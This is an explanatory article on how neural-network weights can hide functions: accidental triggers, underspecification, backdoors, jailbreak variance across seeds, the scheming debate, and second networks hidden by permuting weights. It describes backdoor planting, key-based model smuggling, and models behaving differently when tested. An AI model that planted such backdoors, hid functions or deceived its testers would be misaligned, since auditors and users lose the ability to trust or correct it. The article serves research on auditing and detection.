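# Hidden functions in neural-network weights

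## What it means for weights to hide a function

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The code that uses them is short and mostly multiplies and adds. Engineers write that code and choose the data, then an automatic procedure called training sets the weights, of which a large language model has billions. Nobody chose the weights individually, so nobody can look up what a particular weight is for. People usually find out what a network does by running it and watching the output. A hidden function is behaviour, knowledge or computation that the weights support but a stated kind of check does not reveal.

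People worry about hidden functions for different reasons. US intelligence agencies worry about sabotage. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a research programme, under way from 2020, against malicious functions that stay dormant in normal testing. Others worry about privacy. In *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, Shmatikov and Song point out that accuracy on test data shows whether a model has learned its task but not what else it has learned. Three questions are separate, though people often argue from one to another: whether weights can hold hidden functions at all, whether ordinary training puts them there, and whether an inspector could ever show that a given network has none.

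### A network with six weights

Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* takes a loan-approval network as its example, and a toy version is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a bank feeds in two numbers for each applicant: x₁, the income in tens of thousands of dollars, and x₂, which is 1 if the application came on paper and 0 if it came online. The bank wants a score equal to x₁ and approves anyone who scores 2 or more. The network has two neurons, A and B, each of which multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum on if it is positive and 0 if it is not:

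A = max(0, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)

B = max(0, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

score = pA + qB

The six weights are a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂, p and q. The values of A and B for a particular application are activations, which change with every input while the weights stay the same. Training normally starts from random weights, but rounder numbers make the arithmetic easier, so let a₁ = 1, a₂ = 3, b₁ = 0, b₂ = 1, p = 0.5 and q = 0.

The first training example is an online applicant with an income of $10,000, so x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, and the right score is 1. The network computes A = 1 and B = 0 and returns 0.5. The loss measures how wrong this score is. Here it is the squared error, 0.25. Gradient descent, the usual training method, computes a gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for p is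 2 × (0.5 − 1) × A = −1, and the gradient for a₁ is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × p × x₁ = −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, p rises to 0.6 and a₁ to 1.05, the score becomes 0.63, and the loss falls to about 0.14.

The other four weights do not change. The gradient for a₂ contains the factor x₂, which is 0 for anyone who applied online. The weights b₁ and b₂ do not affect the score while q is 0, and q does not affect it while B is 0. Repeating the step on the same example brings p to about 0.84 and a₁ to about 1.20. Their product is 1, so the network now returns the right score for every online applicant.

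The bank then tests the network on 1,000 held-out examples, which it kept back from training. All are online applications, and the network gets every one right. The training and test examples come from the same training distribution, the range and frequencies of inputs from which the bank drew its data, and that distribution contains no paper forms. The first applicant to file on paper has no income. For this person A = 3, so the score is 0.84 × 3, or about 2.5, and the bank approves the loan.

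If the bank notices, it can fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Here, that dataset would be some paper applications with their correct scores. For these applications x₂ is 1, so the gradient for a₂ is no longer 0 and training now changes the weight.

Larger networks work the same way, but with many layers of neurons, each feeding the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers respond to edges and simple shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into objects and faces. The network also learns these intermediate features during training, without programmers specifying them.

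Training is no longer the only way to set a network's weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) recounts that researchers at MIT reported on 2 November 2026 that a general-purpose language model, GPT-6 Astra, could read and write the weights of small networks directly. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. In 14 of 20 attempts, Claude correctly named the Atari game a network played from its 13,586 weights alone. It also wrote a Go-playing network of 1.48 million weights without any training. It was much worse at identifying a network's training data. Shown three networks trained on English, romanised Japanese and Python code, it answered "English" in all 15 runs. A language model can therefore sometimes tell what a network does from its weights, but a fluent answer may be a guess.

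### What weights can hide

The toy network shows the simplest case, where a behaviour is hidden because nobody tried the inputs that produce it. The mark for a paper form is a trigger, an input feature that switches on a behaviour otherwise absent. Anyone who sends the right input sees the behaviour at once, so the only difficulty is knowing which input to send.

Information that the network contains but no ordinary output reveals is a different case. If a₂ is set to 0 and nothing else changes, the score equals the income on every possible application, paper or online, so there is no revealing input to find. Yet neuron B still takes the value 1 for paper and 0 for online, even though this value no longer affects the score. Shmatikov and Song found something similar in a network trained to classify photographs of faces by gender. Its last layer grouped the faces by gender, but lower layers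 had also separated them by race, which was not part of the task.

In a language model, the unexpressed information may be a fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge when some score computed from its activations ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more accurately than any score computed from its output probabilities. For some questions, the paper's activation-based score ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

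The weights would compute some other functions only if someone altered them. In the modified loan network, raising q from 0 to 2 gives paper applicants two more points, enough for a loan with no income. Before the change, no input produced this behaviour, and it would be odd to say that the network was already computing it, but B was already in place and only one weight had to change. Fine-tuning makes such changes in real models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) recommends that auditors use it to search for harmful dormant capabilities, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a series of experiments in which a little further training removed safety behaviour that earlier fine-tuning had installed.

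The alteration can also be a rearrangement of the weights. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network trained to perform a public task with its weights in their normal order and a secret task when they are shuffled according to a key.

This last kind of hiding needs a limit on how much the weights can be changed. Without one, every network of the same shape would count as hidden in the loan network, because resetting all six weights could turn it into any of them.

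### What the inspector has

How well a function stays hidden depends on who inspects the network and what they have access to. Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an inspector only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the inspector see the weights and activations and fine-tune the network. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include, for example, the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word. Outside-the-box access covers information that is not in the network, including training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. A black-box inspector has to guess which inputs matter, because there are far too many to try them all.

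Theorists also consider a hypothetical inspector who has the weights and unlimited computing time. This separates functions that would take too long to find from those that no amount of work would find. The table pairs each inspector with each kind of hidden function. A probe, in the middle column, is a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from a network's activations.

| What the weights hide | Outputs only | Weights as well, realistic computing time | Weights and unlimited computing time |
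|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on untried inputs | The bank tests 1,000 online applications and never learns that paper ones pass. | An engineer spots the stray 3 among six weights. Among millions she may not. | Running every possible input exposes every wrong approval, but not whether anyone arranged it. |
| Information that no output expresses | Scores never vary with the form, so no test shows that neuron B records it. | A probe reads "paper" from B, provided someone thinks to look for it. | A strong enough decoder can work out race from any layer that preserves the photograph, so success says little about the network. |
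| A function the weights would compute if altered | A chatbot refuses a request, and looks the same whether or not brief fine-tuning would make it comply. | The engineer raises q to 2 and sees paper forms gain two points. | Trying every order of the weights finds the secret network, and perhaps others that nobody stored. |

The right-hand column has entries because an inspector with unlimited time can compute anything but may still have no way to interpret what she finds. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the sharpest case. It shows how the trainer of a certain class of network can secretly arrange for pairs of very different inputs to get almost the same output. Exhaustive search would find such pairs, but honestly trained networks of that class contain them too. The altered and honest networks follow so nearly the same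 probability distribution that no algorithm, however slow, can reliably distinguish them.

A description of a function as "hidden" is incomplete unless it names the check the function is hidden from, because one check may miss a function that another easily detects. One of the backdoors that Quanta Magazine describes provably escapes every test based on inputs and outputs. In its simplest form, however, it is a separate piece of code attached to the network, and anyone who opened the file might notice it.

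A claim that something is hidden should also be limited to the checks that somebody actually ran. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge by comparison with every possible score based on output probabilities, but no experiment can try them all, and theirs tried a few standard ones. Strictly, they found knowledge that those scores miss. Their "external" scores also use probabilities that Casper and colleagues class as grey-box access and that a person typing questions into a chat window never sees. Anyone who claims that a model hides nothing should likewise specify which inspector could have found something hidden, using what, and in how much time.

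### Installed and unplanned functions

The loan network favored paper forms by accident, because of its starting weights. A dishonest engineer who wanted to get loans for friends could set a₂ to 3 on purpose, and the bank would receive the same six numbers. Nobody could distinguish the two histories by studying the weights, even with unlimited computing power, because the files are identical. Any evidence of intent would be outside the network, in the training data, the code or the engineer's correspondence.

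A backdoor is a hidden function that someone installed deliberately and that a trigger activates. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. The attacker adds a fixed pattern, such as a small red square, to around 1% of the training images and changes their labels to "dog". The trained network then classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels any picture with the red square a dog. When researchers install a function like this in their own models to test a detection method, it is called a planted behaviour. The TrojAI programme, for example, trained models with known triggers and scored other teams' detectors on them.

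Triggers also occur without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, towards the label "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, an installed trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already in the data. Reese and colleagues reached a similar view after years of building detectors. They describe "natural trojans", which make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

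Still, some planted backdoors have properties that, as far as anyone has observed, natural weaknesses lack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, notes that anyone might exploit a natural weakness, whereas the backdoors it constructs work only for someone who holds a secret key and need far smaller changes to the input.

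Evidence about installed functions does not transfer easily to unplanned ones. One successful construction is enough to show that weights can hide a backdoor, and because the builder knows what is there, a detector's hits and misses are easy to count. But this does not show how often ordinary training produces something similar. To learn that, researchers have to search networks that nobody tampered with. They don't know in advance what those networks contain, so a failed search may mean only that the search was poor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet. Existing scanners, designed for injected backdoors, found at most 65.

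## Why training data and test scores do not settle what the weights compute

An engineer who writes an ordinary program decides what it does in each case, but people who train a network control its behavior only indirectly. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) says that developers of a language model choose its basic architecture, the broad type of training data and the high-level training algorithm. The mechanisms inside the model emerge from these choices, and he admits that developers understand them poorly. He compares the work to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species, the light and the trellis but not the position of each leaf. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable models, so he has no obvious reason to understate his control. His statement is still testimony, but a more general argument explains why it should be true.

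### The argument step by step

1. Developers choose the training data, the loss, the architecture (how many neurons there are and how they connect) and the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples.
2. Gradient descent then sets the weights.
3. The loss depends on the network's outputs for the training inputs. No other input contributes to it.
4. The architecture can represent many functions that do equally well on the training inputs. Some of them also do equally well on fresh inputs of the same kind, yet differ on other inputs.
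5. A held-out test uses fresh inputs of the same kind, so it cannot tell the functions in this last group apart.
6. The data, the loss and the test score therefore do not determine which of these functions the weights compute.

The loan network illustrates all six steps. Training sets p and a₁, but a₂ could be 3, 0 or −40 and q could be any number, and every online applicant would still get the right score. Infinitely many settings of the six weights get a perfect test score but give paper applicants very different scores.

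The conclusion does not imply that a network computes anything harmful, or even anything its developers would dislike. A network may do exactly what they wanted on every input, but its test score would not show this. Step 4 is also a factual claim that could be true of a toy network with six weights but false of the networks people use.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different networks with equally strong held-out performance. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days an infection lasts. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and this rate is all that can be estimated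 from early case counts. It is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well but forecast different epidemics. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, which gives about 30% in the first case and 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting guess for D, and some of the predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

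Networks also fail for a more familiar reason: their training data contain misleading patterns. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. The ink helps on the test, so any network that trains well on those photographs should learn to use it, and retraining would reproduce the fault. If the data instead leave a network's behavior on some inputs underspecified, networks that differ only in their random seed should behave differently on those inputs. This gives researchers a way to test step 4.

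### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy began with the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples, a collection called MNLI. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final classifier and in the order of the examples. They scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs.

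The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect networks that rely on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that answers "it follows" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first will get this wrong. On pairs of this kind, the copies scored from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. On pairs that contained a prepositional phrase, they scored from 4% to 76%. Guessing would score about 50%, so a copy that scores 0% is applying a rule, which was not apparent from its MNLI score.

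The copies' results were fairly consistent in five of the six broad categories of HANS. Sometimes they were consistently wrong. No copy got more than 4% right on misleading sentences in the passive voice, so all 100 runs shared that fault, as with the surgical ink. Even the best copies handled grammar poorly, doing only modestly better than chance on most of the word-overlap pairs.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 copies. They found that the copies that used sentence structure and the copies that relied on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low-loss weight settings surrounded by settings with higher loss. Further training on the same data would therefore probably not have turned one kind of copy into the other.

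D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in several fields. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ImageNet, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed mattered much more for some distortions than for others. A classifier's score on the original images did not predict its score on the distorted ones. Even on the original images, where their scores were nearly the same, two of these classifiers disagreed on 16% of the answers. They disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

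Their medical results are more mixed. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions seemed to differ in how well they worked for patients with different skin types, but sampling noise could explain most of that variation. The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed well with human ratings, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. They varied much more in how closely their associations between gender and profession matched American employment statistics, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

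Some of the variation between seeds in studies like these comes from small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller one, error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but the paper estimates that only 0.21 points would remain with unlimited test data. For the larger one, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. D'Amour and colleagues found that their classifiers differed by more than chance would produce on ObjectNet, but not on the ordinary test. The range that McCoy and colleagues found, from 0% to 66%, is far too wide to be sampling noise.

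A random seed may do well on a test by chance. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to an input leave a network's answer unchanged. Among networks that classify handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For the Mars Frost dataset, the lowest correlation was 31.1%. Training several networks and keeping the one with the best result is therefore not a dependable way to find one that will do well on other data.

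### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of all inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be without making a clean record surprising, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

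Even this bound holds only if the tests are independent, whoever marks them recognises a failure, and the inputs come from the same distribution as those in actual use. The bank's 1,000 clean tests put the error rate for online applicants below about 0.3%, but set no limit on the rate for paper applicants.

The third condition fails completely if someone is looking for inputs that cause trouble, or already knows one. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is realistic, and it allows 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible ten-token sequences. A computer that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to try them all. If exactly one sequence is a trigger, the person who chose it can use it on the first attempt, but a tester who picks sequences at random has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of hitting it each time and should expect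 10,000 clean results from 10,000 tests.

This count is the worst case for the tester because it assumes that only the exact sequence works and that a near miss has no visible effect. A shorter or looser trigger would be much easier to find, and an inspector with white-box access does not have to guess blindly. Still, the count shows that no feasible number of random tests can rule out a trigger of this kind. Only a proof that covers all inputs at once could do so.

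Testers can also choose their inputs deliberately. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which might compare a network's accuracy across groups of people, change the conditions under which the data were collected, or alter a detail that should not affect the answer and check whether the answer changes. HANS is a stress test, and it exposed the word-overlap rule efficiently because its designers already suspected that networks would learn that rule.

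Deceit is harder to test for than a shortcut. Amodei points out that observing a model from the outside is an unreliable way to detect deceit, and compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody would rely on them. The 3/n bound fails here too, because if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, test inputs and real inputs are no longer samples from one distribution. Passing every test then bounds only the failure rate under test.

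### The objection that a network only stores statistics

People sometimes argue that a neural network contains only the statistics of its training data. If so, it is a mistake to speak of hidden functions, and the way to find out what is in the weights is to look at the data.

The weights depend only on the data, the seed and the training procedure, but the data alone does not determine them. The stray 3 in the loan network was a starting weight that training never changed, so no study of the bank's data would have revealed it. The statistics of the data also do not fix how a network behaves on every input. The 100 copies of BERT were trained on identical data, yet they gave different answers about whether the lawyer had visited the doctor.

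Those copies are old and small by current standards, and they differed only in a brief final stage of training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) introduced differences throughout training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it has learned to refuse. The researchers trained three models on each of 25 data mixtures, changing only the seed between the three. They then made two versions of each model, using the same safety training examples in a different order, which gave 150 models. They tested each one on more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

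Two models that shared their initial training failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate training runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. The data had more influence on how often a model failed than on which prompts it failed. It accounted for roughly half of the variation in failure rate between models, although that estimate has a wide uncertainty range.

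Chang and colleagues also repeated one training run with the same data and seed. The resulting models correlated with the originals and with each other at only 0.844, much closer to the figure for separate seeds than to the figure for a shared run. The likely cause is that graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences grow during training. Even the true reading of the objection therefore needs a correction, because data, seed and written procedure are not quite enough to reproduce a model unless the procedure includes the exact order of the arithmetic.

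These results have limits. The largest models had a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. The program that judged the responses missed many refusals, and correcting for this cut the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. When two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand, the gap between shared and separate runs shrank but did not disappear. The correlation of 0.811 is also high. All the models tended to refuse the most obviously harmful requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks, so the data and the safety training determined much of their behaviour.

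Language models trained with different random seeds do not steadily become more alike as they improve. Training pushes a model's next-token probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, so models that fitted the source of the text perfectly would all make identical predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five seeds at each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At first the models became more alike, because all of them learned how common each word is. When they began to use context, they moved sharply apart, even though the loss kept falling. They then slowly grew more alike again. The larger models did this faster, while the smallest never really converged. On rare tokens, the models ended further apart than they had been before any training.

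For common text, then, the objection may become more accurate as models grow. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) also found that language models trained from three seeds scored similarly on grammar tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and the gap was at most 0.160 in nine out of ten conditions. Basic grammar occurs in almost every sentence, so one would expect the data to settle it.

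Even a perfect fit to the source of the text would not fully determine what a model computes. The loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so a context that never occurs has no effect on it. Two models could both fit perfectly and still respond differently to a ten-token sequence that nobody would ever write. Two networks that agreed on every output could also arrive at those outputs in different ways. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds that different internal mechanisms can agree on everything an outside observer can measure.

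### The objection that training prefers simple functions

A stronger objection is that, although many functions fit the data, training is not equally likely to produce each of them. If gradient descent is strongly biased toward simple functions, training may never produce the strange ones. Researchers have argued about this mostly in connection with scheming, which would be the most worrying kind of hidden function. A scheming AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later.

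The dispute is over counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, gives their general form: if we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applied this to goals. Many different goals would lead a system to scheme and still do well in training, while a system that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect a schemer.

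Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every problem is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has more than 430 million digits. Training on 992 problems fixes only those answers. Among the functions that fit the training set perfectly, the share that gets even half of the remaining problems right is so small that the mathematical software they tried could not compute it. By the logic of counting, the network should therefore fail on new problems, but in the experiment they cite, it generalised to them. Networks with more neurons per layer can also represent more functions that generalise badly, yet they usually generalise better.

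Belrose and Pope think the mistake is to treat every possible outcome as equally probable. This assumption, called the principle of indifference, gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. It works for dice because people make dice to be fair, but nobody designed gradient descent to pick functions with equal probability.

They also cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that gives evidence for both sides. These researchers trained networks with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data and close to random guessing on new data. Their weights were often near those of an ordinarily trained network that scored 98.5% on new data. So step 4 of the argument holds for real architectures, since functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere do exist,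 but ordinary training did not produce them. However, these networks would have failed any held-out test, and the argument in this section concerns functions that pass one.

In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, several commenters replied that the parody should count settings of the weights rather than functions, because training selects weights. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones do. By analogy, suppose a computer program has 30 bits. A function that needs only 10 of them leaves 20 free, so about a million different programs compute it. A function that needs 25 bits leaves 5 free, so only 32 programs compute it. If the argument counts settings of the weights, it predicts that networks will generalise, and the parody no longer refutes it. But it also predicts that training will find the simplest function that fits, which may not be the one the developers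 intended.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of learning to fetch the coin. Both rules fitted the training data, and going right is arguably the simpler one. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the agent learned to fetch it, although the new data still fitted any number of other, bizarre rules. The fix also required somebody to notice that the coin's fixed position left the goal ambiguous.

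The two sides still disagree about whether scheming is simple in the relevant sense. Belrose and Pope argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. A commenter replied that, for very capable systems, the preference against such complexity cannot be counted again, because anyone who assumes a system can plan and deceive has already assumed that training overcame it. Neither side had measurements of how often training produces schemers.

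If Belrose and Pope are right about smoothness, narrow triggers should rarely arise by accident, but that would not protect against a deliberate backdoor. The attacker with the red square has changed which functions fit the training data, so a network that ignored the square would have a higher loss.

A related objection is that training can remove whatever the data do not use. Plain gradient descent does not, which is why a₂ stayed at 3 in the loan network. But many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, a technique called weight decay. If each step removes 0.1% of a₂, it falls to about 1.1 after 1,000 steps and to 0.02 after 5,000. The paper applicant with no income then scores almost zero, and the bank turns the loan down. Weight decay is therefore a reason to expect fewer accidents of this sort in practice.

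Weight decay gets the right result here partly by luck. If the bank had wanted paper applicants to score one point less than online applicants with the same income, an a₂ of 0 would also be wrong, and the model would still pass the tests. Weight decay also cannot remove a function that shares its weights with a useful one. That may be why Shmatikov and Song's gender classifier also separated faces by race.

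Any preference that training has for simplicity was already at work in the experiments with different seeds. McCoy and colleagues used BERT's standard fine-tuning code, and their copies still behaved differently. A rule that checks for shared words is also probably simpler than a grasp of grammar, so a preference for simplicity may have encouraged the fault. The evidence against counting arguments defeats the inference from "there are many bad functions" to "training will probably produce one". This section's argument does not rely on that inference; it requires only that training could produce more than one function, which the 100 copies show. Those copies had learned a crude shortcut, far from the elaborate deception that Carlsmith had in mind, and nobody in these experiments was looking for anything more elaborate.

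## Second networks stored in the same weights

Running the copies of BERT on HANS was enough to reveal their differences, but no input can reveal a function that a network's weights would compute only if someone altered or reordered them.

*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, by Guo, Wu and Weinberger, gave the first full demonstration that weights can store a whole second network like this. In their example, an industrial spy wants to smuggle out a company's private model. The spy releases what looks like a harmless image classifier, and an accomplice uses a secret key to shuffle its weights into the private model. The company's security staff may know the method, have the weights and even suspect what the secret task is, lacking only the key.

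### One network, four tasks

The researchers trained a single ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million weights, on four tasks at once. Each task used the same weights in a different order, and training adjusted their values to work well in all four orders. The table compares the percentage of test images that this network classified correctly with the results of networks trained on one task each.

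| Task | Separate networks | One shared network | Separate, no stored averages | Shared, no stored averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 94.45 | 93.83 | 93.35 | 90.04 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 75.14 | 74.89 | 68.22 | 65.81 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.94 | 97.73 | 97.87 | 96.75 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 97.61 | 97.52 | 97.83 | 97.11 |

The standard ResNet-50 rescales its activations using stored averages, and each order of the weights needed its own set. An inspector who found four sets in the file would know something was wrong. The last two columns therefore use a design that stores no averages. Sharing weights reduced performance more in this design, by up to 3.3 points with four tasks, but always by less than one point with two.

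Without the right key, the network did no better on a secret task than a random network. The key can be a few hundred bits long, or even a password a person could remember, because a standard algorithm expands it into a complete ordering of the weights.

### What the hardness theorem shows

Suppose an inspector has a network's weights and some labelled pictures of traffic signs, and she suspects that the network hides a traffic-sign classifier. Guo, Wu and Weinberger formulate her problem as deciding whether any reordering of the weights brings the error on those pictures below a given threshold. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed reordering by running the reordered network, but an efficient algorithm for the problem would give an efficient algorithm for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists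 believe that no such algorithm exists.

One of the proofs starts from a logic puzzle known to be NP-complete. The puzzle consists of groups of three statements, such as "P is true, Q is true, R is false", and the solver must decide which letters are true so that exactly one statement in each group holds. The proof turns this into a question about a network that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Each letter has one weight, +1 if the letter is true and −1 if it is false, so the order of the weights determines which letters are true. Each group becomes an example with an input of +1 for "is true", −1 for "is false" and 0 for letters not in the group. A statement that holds then adds 1 to the output, and one that fails subtracts 1. If exactly one holds, the output is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and otherwise it is −3, 1 or 3. The correct output for every example is set to −1, so an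 ordering with no errors solves the puzzle. Reordering the weights doesn't change how many are +1, so the solver repeats this for each possible number of true letters.

An efficient method that worked for every network and every dataset would therefore solve all these puzzles. But this concerns only the worst case, and many of the puzzles are easy. If no two groups share a letter, one can solve each group separately, however many there are. The theorem doesn't establish whether a ResNet-50 and a set of traffic signs are more like the easy puzzles or the hard ones. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, not just in the worst case.

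The theorem also covers every possible reordering, but the spy generates one from a key, so a search only has to cover the possible keys. If the key is a password with 40 bits of randomness, there are about 10¹² possibilities, and a thousand machines each trying 1,000 keys a second would get through them in under two weeks. A random 256-bit key would put the search out of reach, but that protection depends on the key's length and the quality of the shuffling algorithm, which the theorem doesn't address.

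### Good reorderings of innocent networks

Even an inspector who could find a reordering of the weights that does a second task would have trouble telling whether someone had hidden it there. Guo, Wu and Weinberger took networks trained only on a public task and looked for reorderings that did a different one. After reordering, a network trained on CIFAR-100 reached 90.6% on CIFAR-10, one trained on house numbers reached 91.46%, and one trained on traffic signs reached 89.51%. A network deliberately trained to hide CIFAR-10 behind CIFAR-100 scored 92.84%. To catch that network without accusing people who had hidden nothing, the inspector would have to set her threshold in the narrow gap between 91.46% and 92.84%.

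To find these reorderings, the researchers trained a second network on the secret task, then rearranged the innocent network's weights to match the second network's as closely as possible. This probably works because trained layers contain similar collections of numbers. In *Train-by-Reconnect*, Qiu and Suda (2020) examined VGG16, a well-known image network. When they sorted the weights going into each neuron by size, the neurons in a layer looked almost identical, so most of what the network had learned in training was in the order of the weights.

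Qiu and Suda also trained networks by starting from random weights and changing only their order. On handwritten digits, the error rate was about 0.24%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. In *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators*, Cai, Chen and Qiao (2024) studied simple networks that take one number as input. They proved that if such a network is wide enough, its weights can be reordered to approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as desired. This also holds with high probability for random weights, provided they come in positive and negative pairs and the output can also be rescaled and shifted.

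Deleting weights can also produce a working network. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues took an image network with 69 million random weights and searched for a good subset to keep, setting the others to zero and leaving the kept weights unchanged. With 30% of the weights left, the network classified 73.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which has about as many weights as they kept. Training the full network normally gave 78.1%. The random weights within each layer had the same size and differed only in sign. When the weights were drawn from a bell curve instead, accuracy was 67.95%.

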